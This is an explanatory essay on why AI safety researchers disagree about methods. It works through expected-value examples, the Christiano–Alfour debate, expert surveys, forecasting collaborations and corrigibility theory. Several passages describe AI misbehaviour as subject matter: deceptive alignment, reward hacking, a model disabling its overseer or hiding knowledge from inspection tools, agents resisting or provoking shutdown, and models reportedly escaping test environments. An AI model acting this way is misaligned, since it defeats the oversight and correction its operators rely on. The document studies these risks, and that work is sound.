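Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the original calculation and found that its result depends on its assumptions. He concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out a policy. The same criticism applies to the illustrative numbers above, so counting approvals and choosing a percentage is not a reliable way to estimate an AI safety measure's chances. The seven reasons are more useful than the arithmetic because an observer can check whether each is present.

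Some AI researchers who are free to choose what they work on, and who care about little except reducing the danger from AI, still choose opposite methods. Their disagreement can't be explained by competing duties, which are the reason for delay and neglect in organisations.

### Two researchers who want only to reduce risk

Two researchers with the same goal, Ines and Omar, might have to choose between two research programmes. In programme A, researchers provoke errors in today's models, fix them, and test the fixes. In programme B, they work out in theory what could go wrong in far more capable systems, and look for designs that would be safe without trial and error.

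The value of each programme depends on whether dangerous errors show up early, in systems still too weak to do great harm. If they do, A gives researchers years of practice on the real problem. If they don't, A mostly repairs the wrong faults, and theory is the better preparation. Ines and Omar agree on how many percentage points each programme would take off the risk of catastrophe:

| | Errors show up early | Errors do not show up early |
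|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 1 |
| Programme B | 2 | 6 |

Let *q* be the probability that errors show up early. The expected reduction from A is 10*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 9*q*. For B it is 2*q* + 6(1 − *q*), or 6 − 4*q*. Ines thinks *q* is 80%, so she expects 8.2 points from A and 2.8 from B. Omar thinks it is 30%, so he expects 3.7 points from A and 4.8 from B. Ines should therefore choose A and Omar should choose B, even though they have the same goal, accept the same table and calculate correctly.

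The programmes are equally good when 1 + 9*q* = 6 − 4*q*, which gives *q* = 5/13, or about 38%. Whether errors show up early is therefore a *crux* for both Ines and Omar, a question whose answer would change their view of which programme is better. Ines would switch to B if she learned that errors would not show up early, and Omar would switch to A if he learned that they would.

How much people disagree about methods can be a poor guide to how much their beliefs differ. Someone who puts *q* at 80% and someone who puts it at 40% will both choose A, and may never discover that they disagree about *q*. Someone at 37% will choose a different programme, despite holding almost the same belief as the person at 40%. The two sides can also disagree about how much the choice matters. By Ines's figures, Omar's choice gives up 5.4 points of risk reduction, while by Omar's figures hers gives up only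 1.1, so she may be much more exasperated with him than he is with her.

People who agree on *q* may still choose different programmes. If Omar thought that B would take off 9 points instead of 6 when errors stay hidden, his break-even point would rise to 50%. He and Ines could then both put *q* at 45% and still choose differently, because they disagree about how well the theoretical work would go.

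Not everyone chooses by expected value, particularly when they distrust the probabilities. A person who looks only at the worst outcome will prefer B, which takes off at least 2 points, while A might take off only 1. Someone who wants to limit later regret will prefer A, because A can do at most 5 points worse than B, while B can do 8 points worse than A. Both people accept the figures in the table and refuse to guess at *q*, but they have different attitudes to risk.

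### A disagreement much like theirs

Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a December 2022 discussion between Gabriel Alfour, who worked there, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Both worried that AI systems could disempower humanity, but they disagreed about whether researchers would get useful feedback before that became possible.

In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study this in the lab and measure whether their remedies worked. *Deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, is a harder case. If it turned out to be a real problem, Christiano thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in the same way.

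Alfour doubted that laboratory results would last. For example, developers would probably let models take notes on the internet, and a model that kept part of its knowledge there could evade tools that look for everything in its weights. Christiano asked whether he expected models to develop this ability at about the same time as they became catastrophically dangerous. Alfour replied that he expected the ability to cause the catastrophe. Christiano's question matters because researchers could notice the problem and adapt their tools if the ability came years earlier, and much the same question divides Ines and Omar.

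They agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Both accepted in principle that a model with even a simple workspace, such as pencil and paper, can think in ways that the model alone cannot. Together, the model and workspace might deliberately disempower everyone without the model representing that plan internally.

They also disagreed about what companies would do. Christiano predicted that 5–50% of total investment would go to alignment, and Alfour put it at 1–5%. Part of the gap came from what each of them counted. Christiano suspected that Alfour wouldn't consider much of the spending real alignment work, and Alfour agreed that this was what he had meant. They differed less about delay. Christiano guessed that significant but subtle risks would slow development by three to six months, or by one to two years in his typical bad case. Alfour said he agreed, and attributed much of the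 delay to concern inside the leading companies.

Christiano expected warning signs that would persuade those companies to slow down. He described an experiment in which an overseer catches a model whenever it cheats. The model behaves well until it is clever enough to incapacitate the overseer, then does so without any earlier failed attempts. Alfour thought that bad behaviour in a laboratory would convince few people, and that a model outside the laboratory would not misbehave until it believed it had enough power to succeed. Christiano acknowledged that his hopes might fail. People might recognise the danger but win only a short delay, because nobody could fix the problem or measure it precisely. Deceptive models might also give no comparable warning.

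Since then, developers have disclosed that models broke out of test environments and entered other organisations' computers. Visible misbehaviour has therefore come before any catastrophe, which supports Christiano on that point. Alfour's prediction was about models that would wait for a chance to seize power, and these incidents are little evidence of whether such models will exist.

Christiano's own research was largely theoretical at the time, so expecting early feedback doesn't determine what someone works on. A person may choose a neglected method over the one they consider most promising.

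### Why such forecasts stay apart

Ines's and Omar's estimates might eventually meet if they kept seeing the same evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds on a claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ines's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 that errors show up early, and Omar's 30% is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose they see a result that is twice as probable if errors do not show up early. This halves both their odds, so Ines falls to 67% and Omar to 18%. Both have revised their estimates correctly, but they still choose different programmes.

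Ines would fall below the break-even point only if she saw evidence at least 6.4 times as probable if errors stay hidden as if they show up early. Omar would rise above it after seeing evidence about 1.5 times as probable if errors show up early as if they stay hidden. That isn't much, but evidence about systems that nobody has built is scarce. Suppose researchers catch a model rewriting the tests that grade it. Both Ines and Omar expected models of this strength to make crude mistakes, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither has much reason to change their view. Strong evidence might come only from a system that is already dangerous.

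Hayes points out that when a public policy fails, it may be hard to tell whether the policy itself was bad or was just carried out badly. Suppose a model trained to accept stop orders evades one. Ines can say that the developers used too few examples, and Omar can reply that no number would have been enough, but that single failure does not show which of them is right.

They may also disagree about the likelihood ratio because they have different standards of evidence. Someone trained in experimental science may give little weight to an argument about future systems until a machine demonstrates the effect. One such argument is that a capable planner has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The experimenter will treat this as a hypothesis, while a theorist will treat it as serious evidence. A thousand successful shutdown tests may reassure the experimenter but do little to reassure the theorist,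 who may reply that a weak system's good behaviour proves little if the argument applies only to strong ones.

In the Conjecture discussion, for example, Christiano described training one AI system to judge another's plans, with both learning from the same data. Alfour asked how the judge could learn to assess plans more complex and dangerous than any it had seen. Christiano asked in return why the planner would be able to handle such plans if the judge could not. He found Alfour's answers insufficient because they didn't explain why the judge would fall behind. Alfour expected techniques to fail by default once models moved from the laboratory into the world, so he wanted a reason to think this one would work, while Christiano wanted a specific reason to think it would fail.

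Both demands are reasonable in general. Engineers seldom abandon a working method because it might fail in some unspecified way, but they also don't assume that a bridge design will hold at ten times the length. People have to decide which case advanced AI resembles more, and there is little direct evidence on that either.

People with different interests can keep disagreeing even when good evidence is available. A company that sells AI models earns more if modest safeguards are enough, and a researcher who has spent ten years on one method has a lot to lose by giving it up. Their interests can sway them without any dishonesty if they examine unwelcome arguments for flaws and let welcome ones pass. Interests also affect what people report. Alfour remarked that it is hard to distinguish spending on alignment from spending on public relations to save face after a small accident.

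If people's opinions tend to match their jobs, that is weak evidence that the jobs shaped the opinions. People who think that experiments on large models are the best route to safety have good reason to join a company that owns large models, and people who think companies are reckless have good reason to stay away. The two groups would disagree even if nobody changed their mind after being hired.

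### Five sources of disagreement

People who accept the same principle may disagree about how to implement it because they interpret it differently, hold different values, make different forecasts, apply different standards of evidence or have different interests, and there is a test for each of these causes.

| Source | What people differ over | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What a word or principle refers to | Stop using the word. If they can't find anything left to disagree about, the dispute was verbal. |
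| Values | What matters most, and how much risk is acceptable | Ask both to suppose the same facts and probabilities. If they still choose differently, they differ in values. |
| Forecasts | What AI systems, companies or governments will do | Ask what each would choose if the uncertain question had a known answer. If their choices then match, they differ in forecasts. |
| Standards of evidence | How far an argument or result should change a view | Before an experiment, ask each how far every possible result would move them. If they give different answers to the same result, they differ in standards. |
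| Interests | Who gains and who pays | Ask what each would advise if the gains and costs fell on someone else. If the advice changes, interests were affecting it. |

It makes sense to test for differences in meaning first, because the other answers are hard to interpret if people are using a word differently. Interests are better left until last, because an accusation of bias tends to end a conversation, and someone with a stake in a conclusion may still have a good argument for it. The test for interests is also the least reliable, since people don't always know what they would say in another position. It helps to check whether people with the opposite interest, or none, agree. If a company's rivals and unpaid critics support its claim that a safeguard works, its profits probably don't explain the claim.

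The tests are easy to apply to Ines and Omar. Both would choose programme A if they expected errors to show up early, and programme B if they didn't. Their dispute is therefore about a forecast, though it may remain unsettled because they have different standards of evidence.

Christiano and Alfour disagreed for a wider mix of reasons. Their estimates of alignment spending differed partly because they meant different things by "alignment" and would have counted different projects. They also made different forecasts about whether models would learn to evade researchers' tools before becoming dangerous. They disagreed about whether a technique that works in the laboratory should be trusted outside it largely because they had different standards of evidence, which a better estimate of spending would not have changed.

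## How wide is the disagreement, and does discussion narrow it?

Ines and Omar are invented, and Christiano and Alfour are only two people. Surveys give a rough idea of how many AI researchers disagree and about what, although the samples are small.

### Which research areas experts dispute

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked directly about research methods. They divided technical work on AI safety and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did. For each area, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first measured importance by stating that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second measured tractability by stating that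 an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues used the variance of the scores, roughly their average squared distance from the mean, to show how far raters disagreed. They then averaged the variances for importance and tractability. The result is 0 if everyone gives the same score, and about 2 if people pick among the five scores at random. These are the ten areas with the highest combined variance:

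| Area | What the work involves | Combined variance | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | Designing systems whose behaviour people can check | 2.80 | 12 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | Tracing how parts of a network represent and combine concepts | 2.56 | 6–7 |
| Datacenter security | Protecting the sites where models run | 2.21 | 7 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | Removing or blocking dangerous skills | 2.00 | 5 |
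| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | Making equipment that reveals or resists interference | 1.95 | 7 |
| Hardware-integrated monitoring and verification | Building checks into the hardware | 1.93 | 6–7 |
| Interpretability foundations | Basic theory of how to explain a model | 1.92 | 7–8 |
| Causal incentives | Working out what an agent has reason to do | 1.88 | 10 |
| Robustness to underspecification | Getting good behaviour where the training leaves it open | 1.82 | 6 |
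| Specialized chips for encrypted data | Computing on data without decrypting it | 1.81 | 7 |

The lowest combined variance, 0.29, was for detecting and addressing latent capabilities, which are abilities that a model has but that ordinary tests miss.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts disagree most about implementing safety mechanisms and less about evaluating risks. The table partly supports this, since none of the ten areas is about testing models for dangerous abilities. But feature and circuit analysis, interpretability foundations and causal incentives aim to understand models or agents, and are not mechanisms that prevent harm. The five areas with the lowest variance also include multi-agent security, which is at least as much about protection as about evaluation.

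Another of those five is "validating and applying interpretability methods", with a variance of 0.44. Experts in interpretability disagreed about tracing features and circuits but agreed that it was worth checking whether such methods work. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both support that check because each group expects the results to confirm its view.

### What a handful of raters can show

Because the scores are whole numbers, the published means and variances sometimes reveal the individual answers. Only one set of twelve scores fits the figures for the tractability of verifiable architectures: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Half the raters thought $10 million would bring real progress, a third thought it would not, and eight of the twelve chose an extreme answer. Two sets of seven scores fit the figures for the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and neither contains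 a neutral answer.

Almost everyone thought datacenter security was important, and one or two low scores produced nearly all of its variance of 2.14. Its importance scores were either four 5s, two 4s and a 1, or five 5s and two 2s. Multi-agent security received four 5s and three 4s, a variance of 0.29. If one of the people who gave it a 4 had given it a 1, its variance would also have been 2.14.

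The ranking is therefore fragile. Only 76 areas received enough ratings to analyse, and the ten largest of 76 noisy numbers will include some inflated by chance. The entries aren't independent either. Raters first chose a broad category and then scored the areas within it, so the four entries about hardware and datacenters, with six or seven raters each, may largely reflect the same people's scores. One person who doubts that hardware security matters could have raised the variance of all four.

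The consensus on latent capabilities has a firmer basis. Sixteen people rated this area, more than any other, and none disagreed with either statement.

O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. This makes the scores better informed, but it hides disagreement between fields. If every verification researcher and every interpretability researcher thought highly of their own field and considered the other a waste of money, the survey would show almost perfect agreement. It probably understates the disagreement among AI researchers as a whole, which makes the split among people who know about verifiable architectures more striking.

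O'Brien and colleagues had to leave out 29 areas that received too few ratings, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The survey therefore provides little evidence about researchers who hold the social ideal of alignment. Its respondents do seem to have been hopeful, since 52 of the 53 rated at least one area as both important and tractable.

### Two clusters of belief, or many views

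In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked people about beliefs that might influence their choice of method. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers.

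About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still believe researchers should be concerned about it.

The average scores on a five-point scale show where the groups differed:

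| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The groups were close on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but much further apart on whether people could turn it off anyway. If these small samples are representative, someone who wants to change minds about shutdown should spend less time arguing that AI systems will resist it and more time addressing whether they would succeed.

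Field describes two clusters of belief. In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. People in the first cluster tended to want very capable AI sooner.

These are clusters of beliefs, not people. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25. At that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Correlations like these would appear even if people were spread evenly between the two views rather than divided into two camps.

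Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to a different two-way division, between "ethics" researchers who work on present harms and "alignment" researchers who fear a future catastrophe. They point out that people on each side disagree among themselves and that many people fit neither description. They list nine issues that divide opinion, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly published models will be a significant danger, and how much control individuals should have over AI systems. Nine independent yes-or-no questions would allow 512 combinations of views. In practice some answers go together, as Field's correlations show, but loosely enough to leave many combinations.

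The two stereotyped camps also share a good deal, including support for regulation and a belief that technology companies usually don't take responsible AI seriously. Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting people into camps leaves fewer who can explain each side to the other. Their evidence comes from published arguments, and they don't count how many people hold each position. They also accept that many of the differences stem from one disagreement about the future. Alignment researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

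Even people who share that forecast disagree about a lot. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, the research organisation FAR AI interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading model. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more that humans would gradually lose influence or that institutions would collapse. Four stressed recklessness by companies developing proprietary models, while one worried more about people misusing open ones.

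When the interviewer asked what mistakes the safety community had made, the experts' answers had little in common. Some said it had relied too much on theory, some that it had helped the leading companies and so contributed to a race between them, and some that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. The interviews show that these experts accepted the danger without agreeing on a plan. They are now mainly of historical interest, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, took part.

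### Why talking ought to help

Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term is the usual name for the argument that capable planners have a reason to prevent their own shutdown. Field suggests explaining such concepts first. But low concern may instead cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a worry implausible have little reason to read about it.

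A famous theorem gives a reason to expect discussion to narrow disagreement. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" about the probability of a claim if they meet three conditions. They must update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They must have the same *prior*, the probabilities they start with before seeing any evidence. And their current probabilities for the claim must be *common knowledge*, which means that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Their probabilities must then be equal, even if neither has told the other what evidence they have.

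To prove this, suppose that Ines's probability for a claim is *a*, Omar's is *b*, and both figures are common knowledge. Let *M* be everything that is common knowledge between them. *M* leaves open several possibilities for what Ines has seen, but her probability must be *a* in each of them, since otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. The probability of the claim given *M* is a weighted average of her probabilities in those possibilities, so it is also *a*. The same reasoning about Omar shows that it is *b*. Since they share a prior, they assign the claim the same probability given *M*, so *a* = *b*.

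For example, suppose Ines and Omar both started out 50% confident that dangerous errors show up early. Ines then saw evidence that was four times as likely if they do as if they don't, which raised her confidence to 80%. Omar saw separate evidence that favoured the opposite answer by 7 to 3, which lowered his to 30%. When they compare figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Combining the two gives odds of 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, so both should move to 63%. That is above the break-even point of 38%, so Omar should switch to programme A.

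*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* applies Aumann's theorem to situations where any one of several people can act alone. If five companies could each release a dangerous model, the model comes out as soon as the most optimistic company thinks it is safe, even if the other four are right to hold back. Agreement would remove the problem, but the paper notes scepticism about whether the theorem applies to real disputes, particularly because people may have different priors.

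That assumption probably fails here. If Omar started at 30% and has seen nothing that Ines hasn't, he can infer from her 80% only that she started from a different estimate. Much of the evidence about AI is public, so it is harder to explain large differences by private evidence.

The assumption of common knowledge is doubtful too, because an employee may not want to tell a competitor, or the public, how dangerous they think their own company's model is. Omar would also have to believe that Ines had weighed her evidence properly. People who disagree about AI often think the other side has made a mistake, in which case the other side's confidence gives them no reason to change their minds.

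### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has tested whether discussion narrows disagreement. It first ran a tournament in 2022 in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views. Some readers objected that the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the arguments.

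The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree to represent each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists familiar with the subject.

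The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the questions their disagreement depended on. The sceptics also read material on the case for concern and questioned experts who were concerned. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

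They all forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
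| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but little of this was due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited government or public responses to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a consideration like those the sceptics had raised, which was how often other species died out after humans appeared. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

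The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and afterwards, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. This counts against the idea that unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern, at least among people willing to spend 80 hours on the subject. Most of Field's respondents had probably never spent nearly that long on it, so better explanations might still persuade some of them.

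### How little the cruxes explained

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that events would settle by 2030. The one expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted each possible answer by its probability and calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

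The gain is small partly because a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a participant who starts at 25%. The participant thinks there is a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of a "no", which would raise it to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, or 25%. A "yes" would bring this person most of the way to the sceptics, but the more likely "no" would leave them slightly more worried.

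The concerned participants would have learned most from questions about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but expected to change their minds if someone demonstrated in practice what the theory predicted. The break-ins that developers have since disclosed bear on the METR question but don't settle it, because breaking into a system doesn't show that an AI can survive there and resist shutdown.

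The groups already agreed about much of AI's likely progress, so faster progress would not necessarily have brought them together. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave much closer probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

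Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. These assumptions work much like the priors in Aumann's theorem, so people who start with different ones can share all their evidence and still disagree. They also found that, for each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. They think people would mostly take such a change as a sign of new information, although some might just follow their peers.

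The project's 22 participants took part because they disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics were skilled forecasters from outside AI, so the project measured something narrower than disagreement among AI researchers. Participants also argued about how likely a catastrophe is rather than how to prevent one. One sceptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability and still support the same precautions.

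Other fields show a similar pattern. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Participants rarely gave up their original theory, but Isch and colleagues found that they often came away with a better idea of when each theory holds. These modest results come from research involving a leading advocate of the method, Philip Tetlock, who worked on this study and both of the forecasting projects.

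### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already bet publicly on the same question. They had disagreed for years about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and wanted a prediction that events would soon test.

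*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. Both men thought gold unlikely, but this was the best disagreement they could find. They had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found no clear case that would be settled in time.

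Christiano scored the bet by likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky's probability that an AI would win gold was twice Christiano's, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, a factor of two. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano first suggested that, after a gold medal, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight. When a reader objected, he accepted that this was too strong, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the Olympiad.

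Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano conceded. In July 2025 OpenAI announced, in a post that Simon Willison quoted, that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points on the International Math Olympiad, enough for gold. Shortly before the contest, Christiano had written that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He wrote this in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet.

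According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's model could not solve problem six, usually the hardest. But the model was a language model trained with general-purpose reinforcement learning, whereas Christiano had thought that if an AI did win gold, it would probably be a traditional theorem-proving program in a year with easy problems.

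Before the contest, Christiano said that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. The second change matters for safety because a sudden jump leaves less time to find and fix dangerous errors. But Christiano named no safety method that he would adopt or abandon, and he warned that the result would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence or whether progress is continuous. After the result, one reader commented that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

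The bet settled whose forecast about mathematics was better, but it gave neither man a clear reason to change his approach to AI safety. A more useful bet would be on a question whose answer would favor one approach over the other. For example, researchers could predict at what point, if any, a model trained to accept shutdown would start to resist it, and then test this by making the model more capable while leaving that training unchanged.

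## How should an AI be made to accept correction and shutdown?

An ordinary program stops when its owner closes it, but an AI agent that can foresee being shut down could disable the off switch or persuade its operators not to use it. Researchers have proposed very different ways to build an agent that would do neither.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its usual form. They considered an agent with a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and assumed that the agent chooses whatever action gives the highest number on average. They looked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

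- The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to give the agent its normal utility while it runs and a reward for shutting down after someone presses a button, but this can give it a reason to prevent or provoke the press. Suppose it expects 10 units from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Its expected utility is 6.5 units, so it gains by giving up as much as 3.5 of the 10 units to make sure that nobody does. If the reward for shutting down is 15 instead, the agent gains by provoking a press, and Soares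 and colleagues point out that it might do so by deliberately causing harm.

A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had therefore proposed *utility indifference*, which keeps adjusting the shutdown reward by adding a correction for each action. The correction equals the normal utility the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button, minus the shutdown reward it would expect if somebody did. Each action's expected value is then the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, the correction is a fixed amount, so the agent still does best by shutting down.

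Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button. If it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, for example, it will skip the little extra work needed to make the machines halt on command, because that work brings no benefit unless someone presses the button.

The agent may also press its own shutdown button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 units to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. No press would then mean that the coin landed heads, so the agent values this option at 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. Such an agent would arrange its own shutdown whenever it got bad news, and would also have an incentive to remove anything that might trigger a shutdown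 after good news.

Utility indifference therefore makes the agent shut down after a press, but does not keep it from preventing or causing a press, or ensure that it builds obedient successors. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating expectations might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about obedient successors, because requiring them conflicts with letting the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal. An agent that tried without limit to keep its creations stoppable might waste everything it had on checking them repeatedly. How much time and money it should spend on this was unsettled, so the researchers lacked a clear criterion of success as well as a method.

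### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption that the agent knows its goal. In its model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what the person wants. Once the robot has thought of an action, it can take it immediately, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

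Let *U* be the action's value to the person, who knows it, while the robot has only probabilities. Acting at once is worth the expected value E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*. Waiting is then worth E[π(*U*) × *U*], so the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so a robot that waits gets all the gains and avoids all the losses. Δ therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the robot learns from the person's choice whether the action is a good idea.

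Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 20 × *p*, or 8 − 12*p*. Waiting is then better than acting at once only if *p* is below one third.

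The more confident a robot is that an action is good, the more reliable a person must be for the robot to gain by waiting for them. If the robot is 99% sure, the person must err less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

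Real people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this, and for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction),

where π′ is how much the chance of approval rises with each extra unit of value. The last term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. The σ² term is what it gains because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. Deference therefore pays when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions track what the person wants.

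Designers can't simply make the robot extremely unsure, because it would be of little use. This problem gets worse the more actions the robot has to choose from. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that the basic game also assumes a rational person, a single round and feedback that takes no time or effort, and that small changes to these assumptions can make the robot stop deferring. In the example, if asking takes 3 units of the person's time, the robot should wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1 time in 12.

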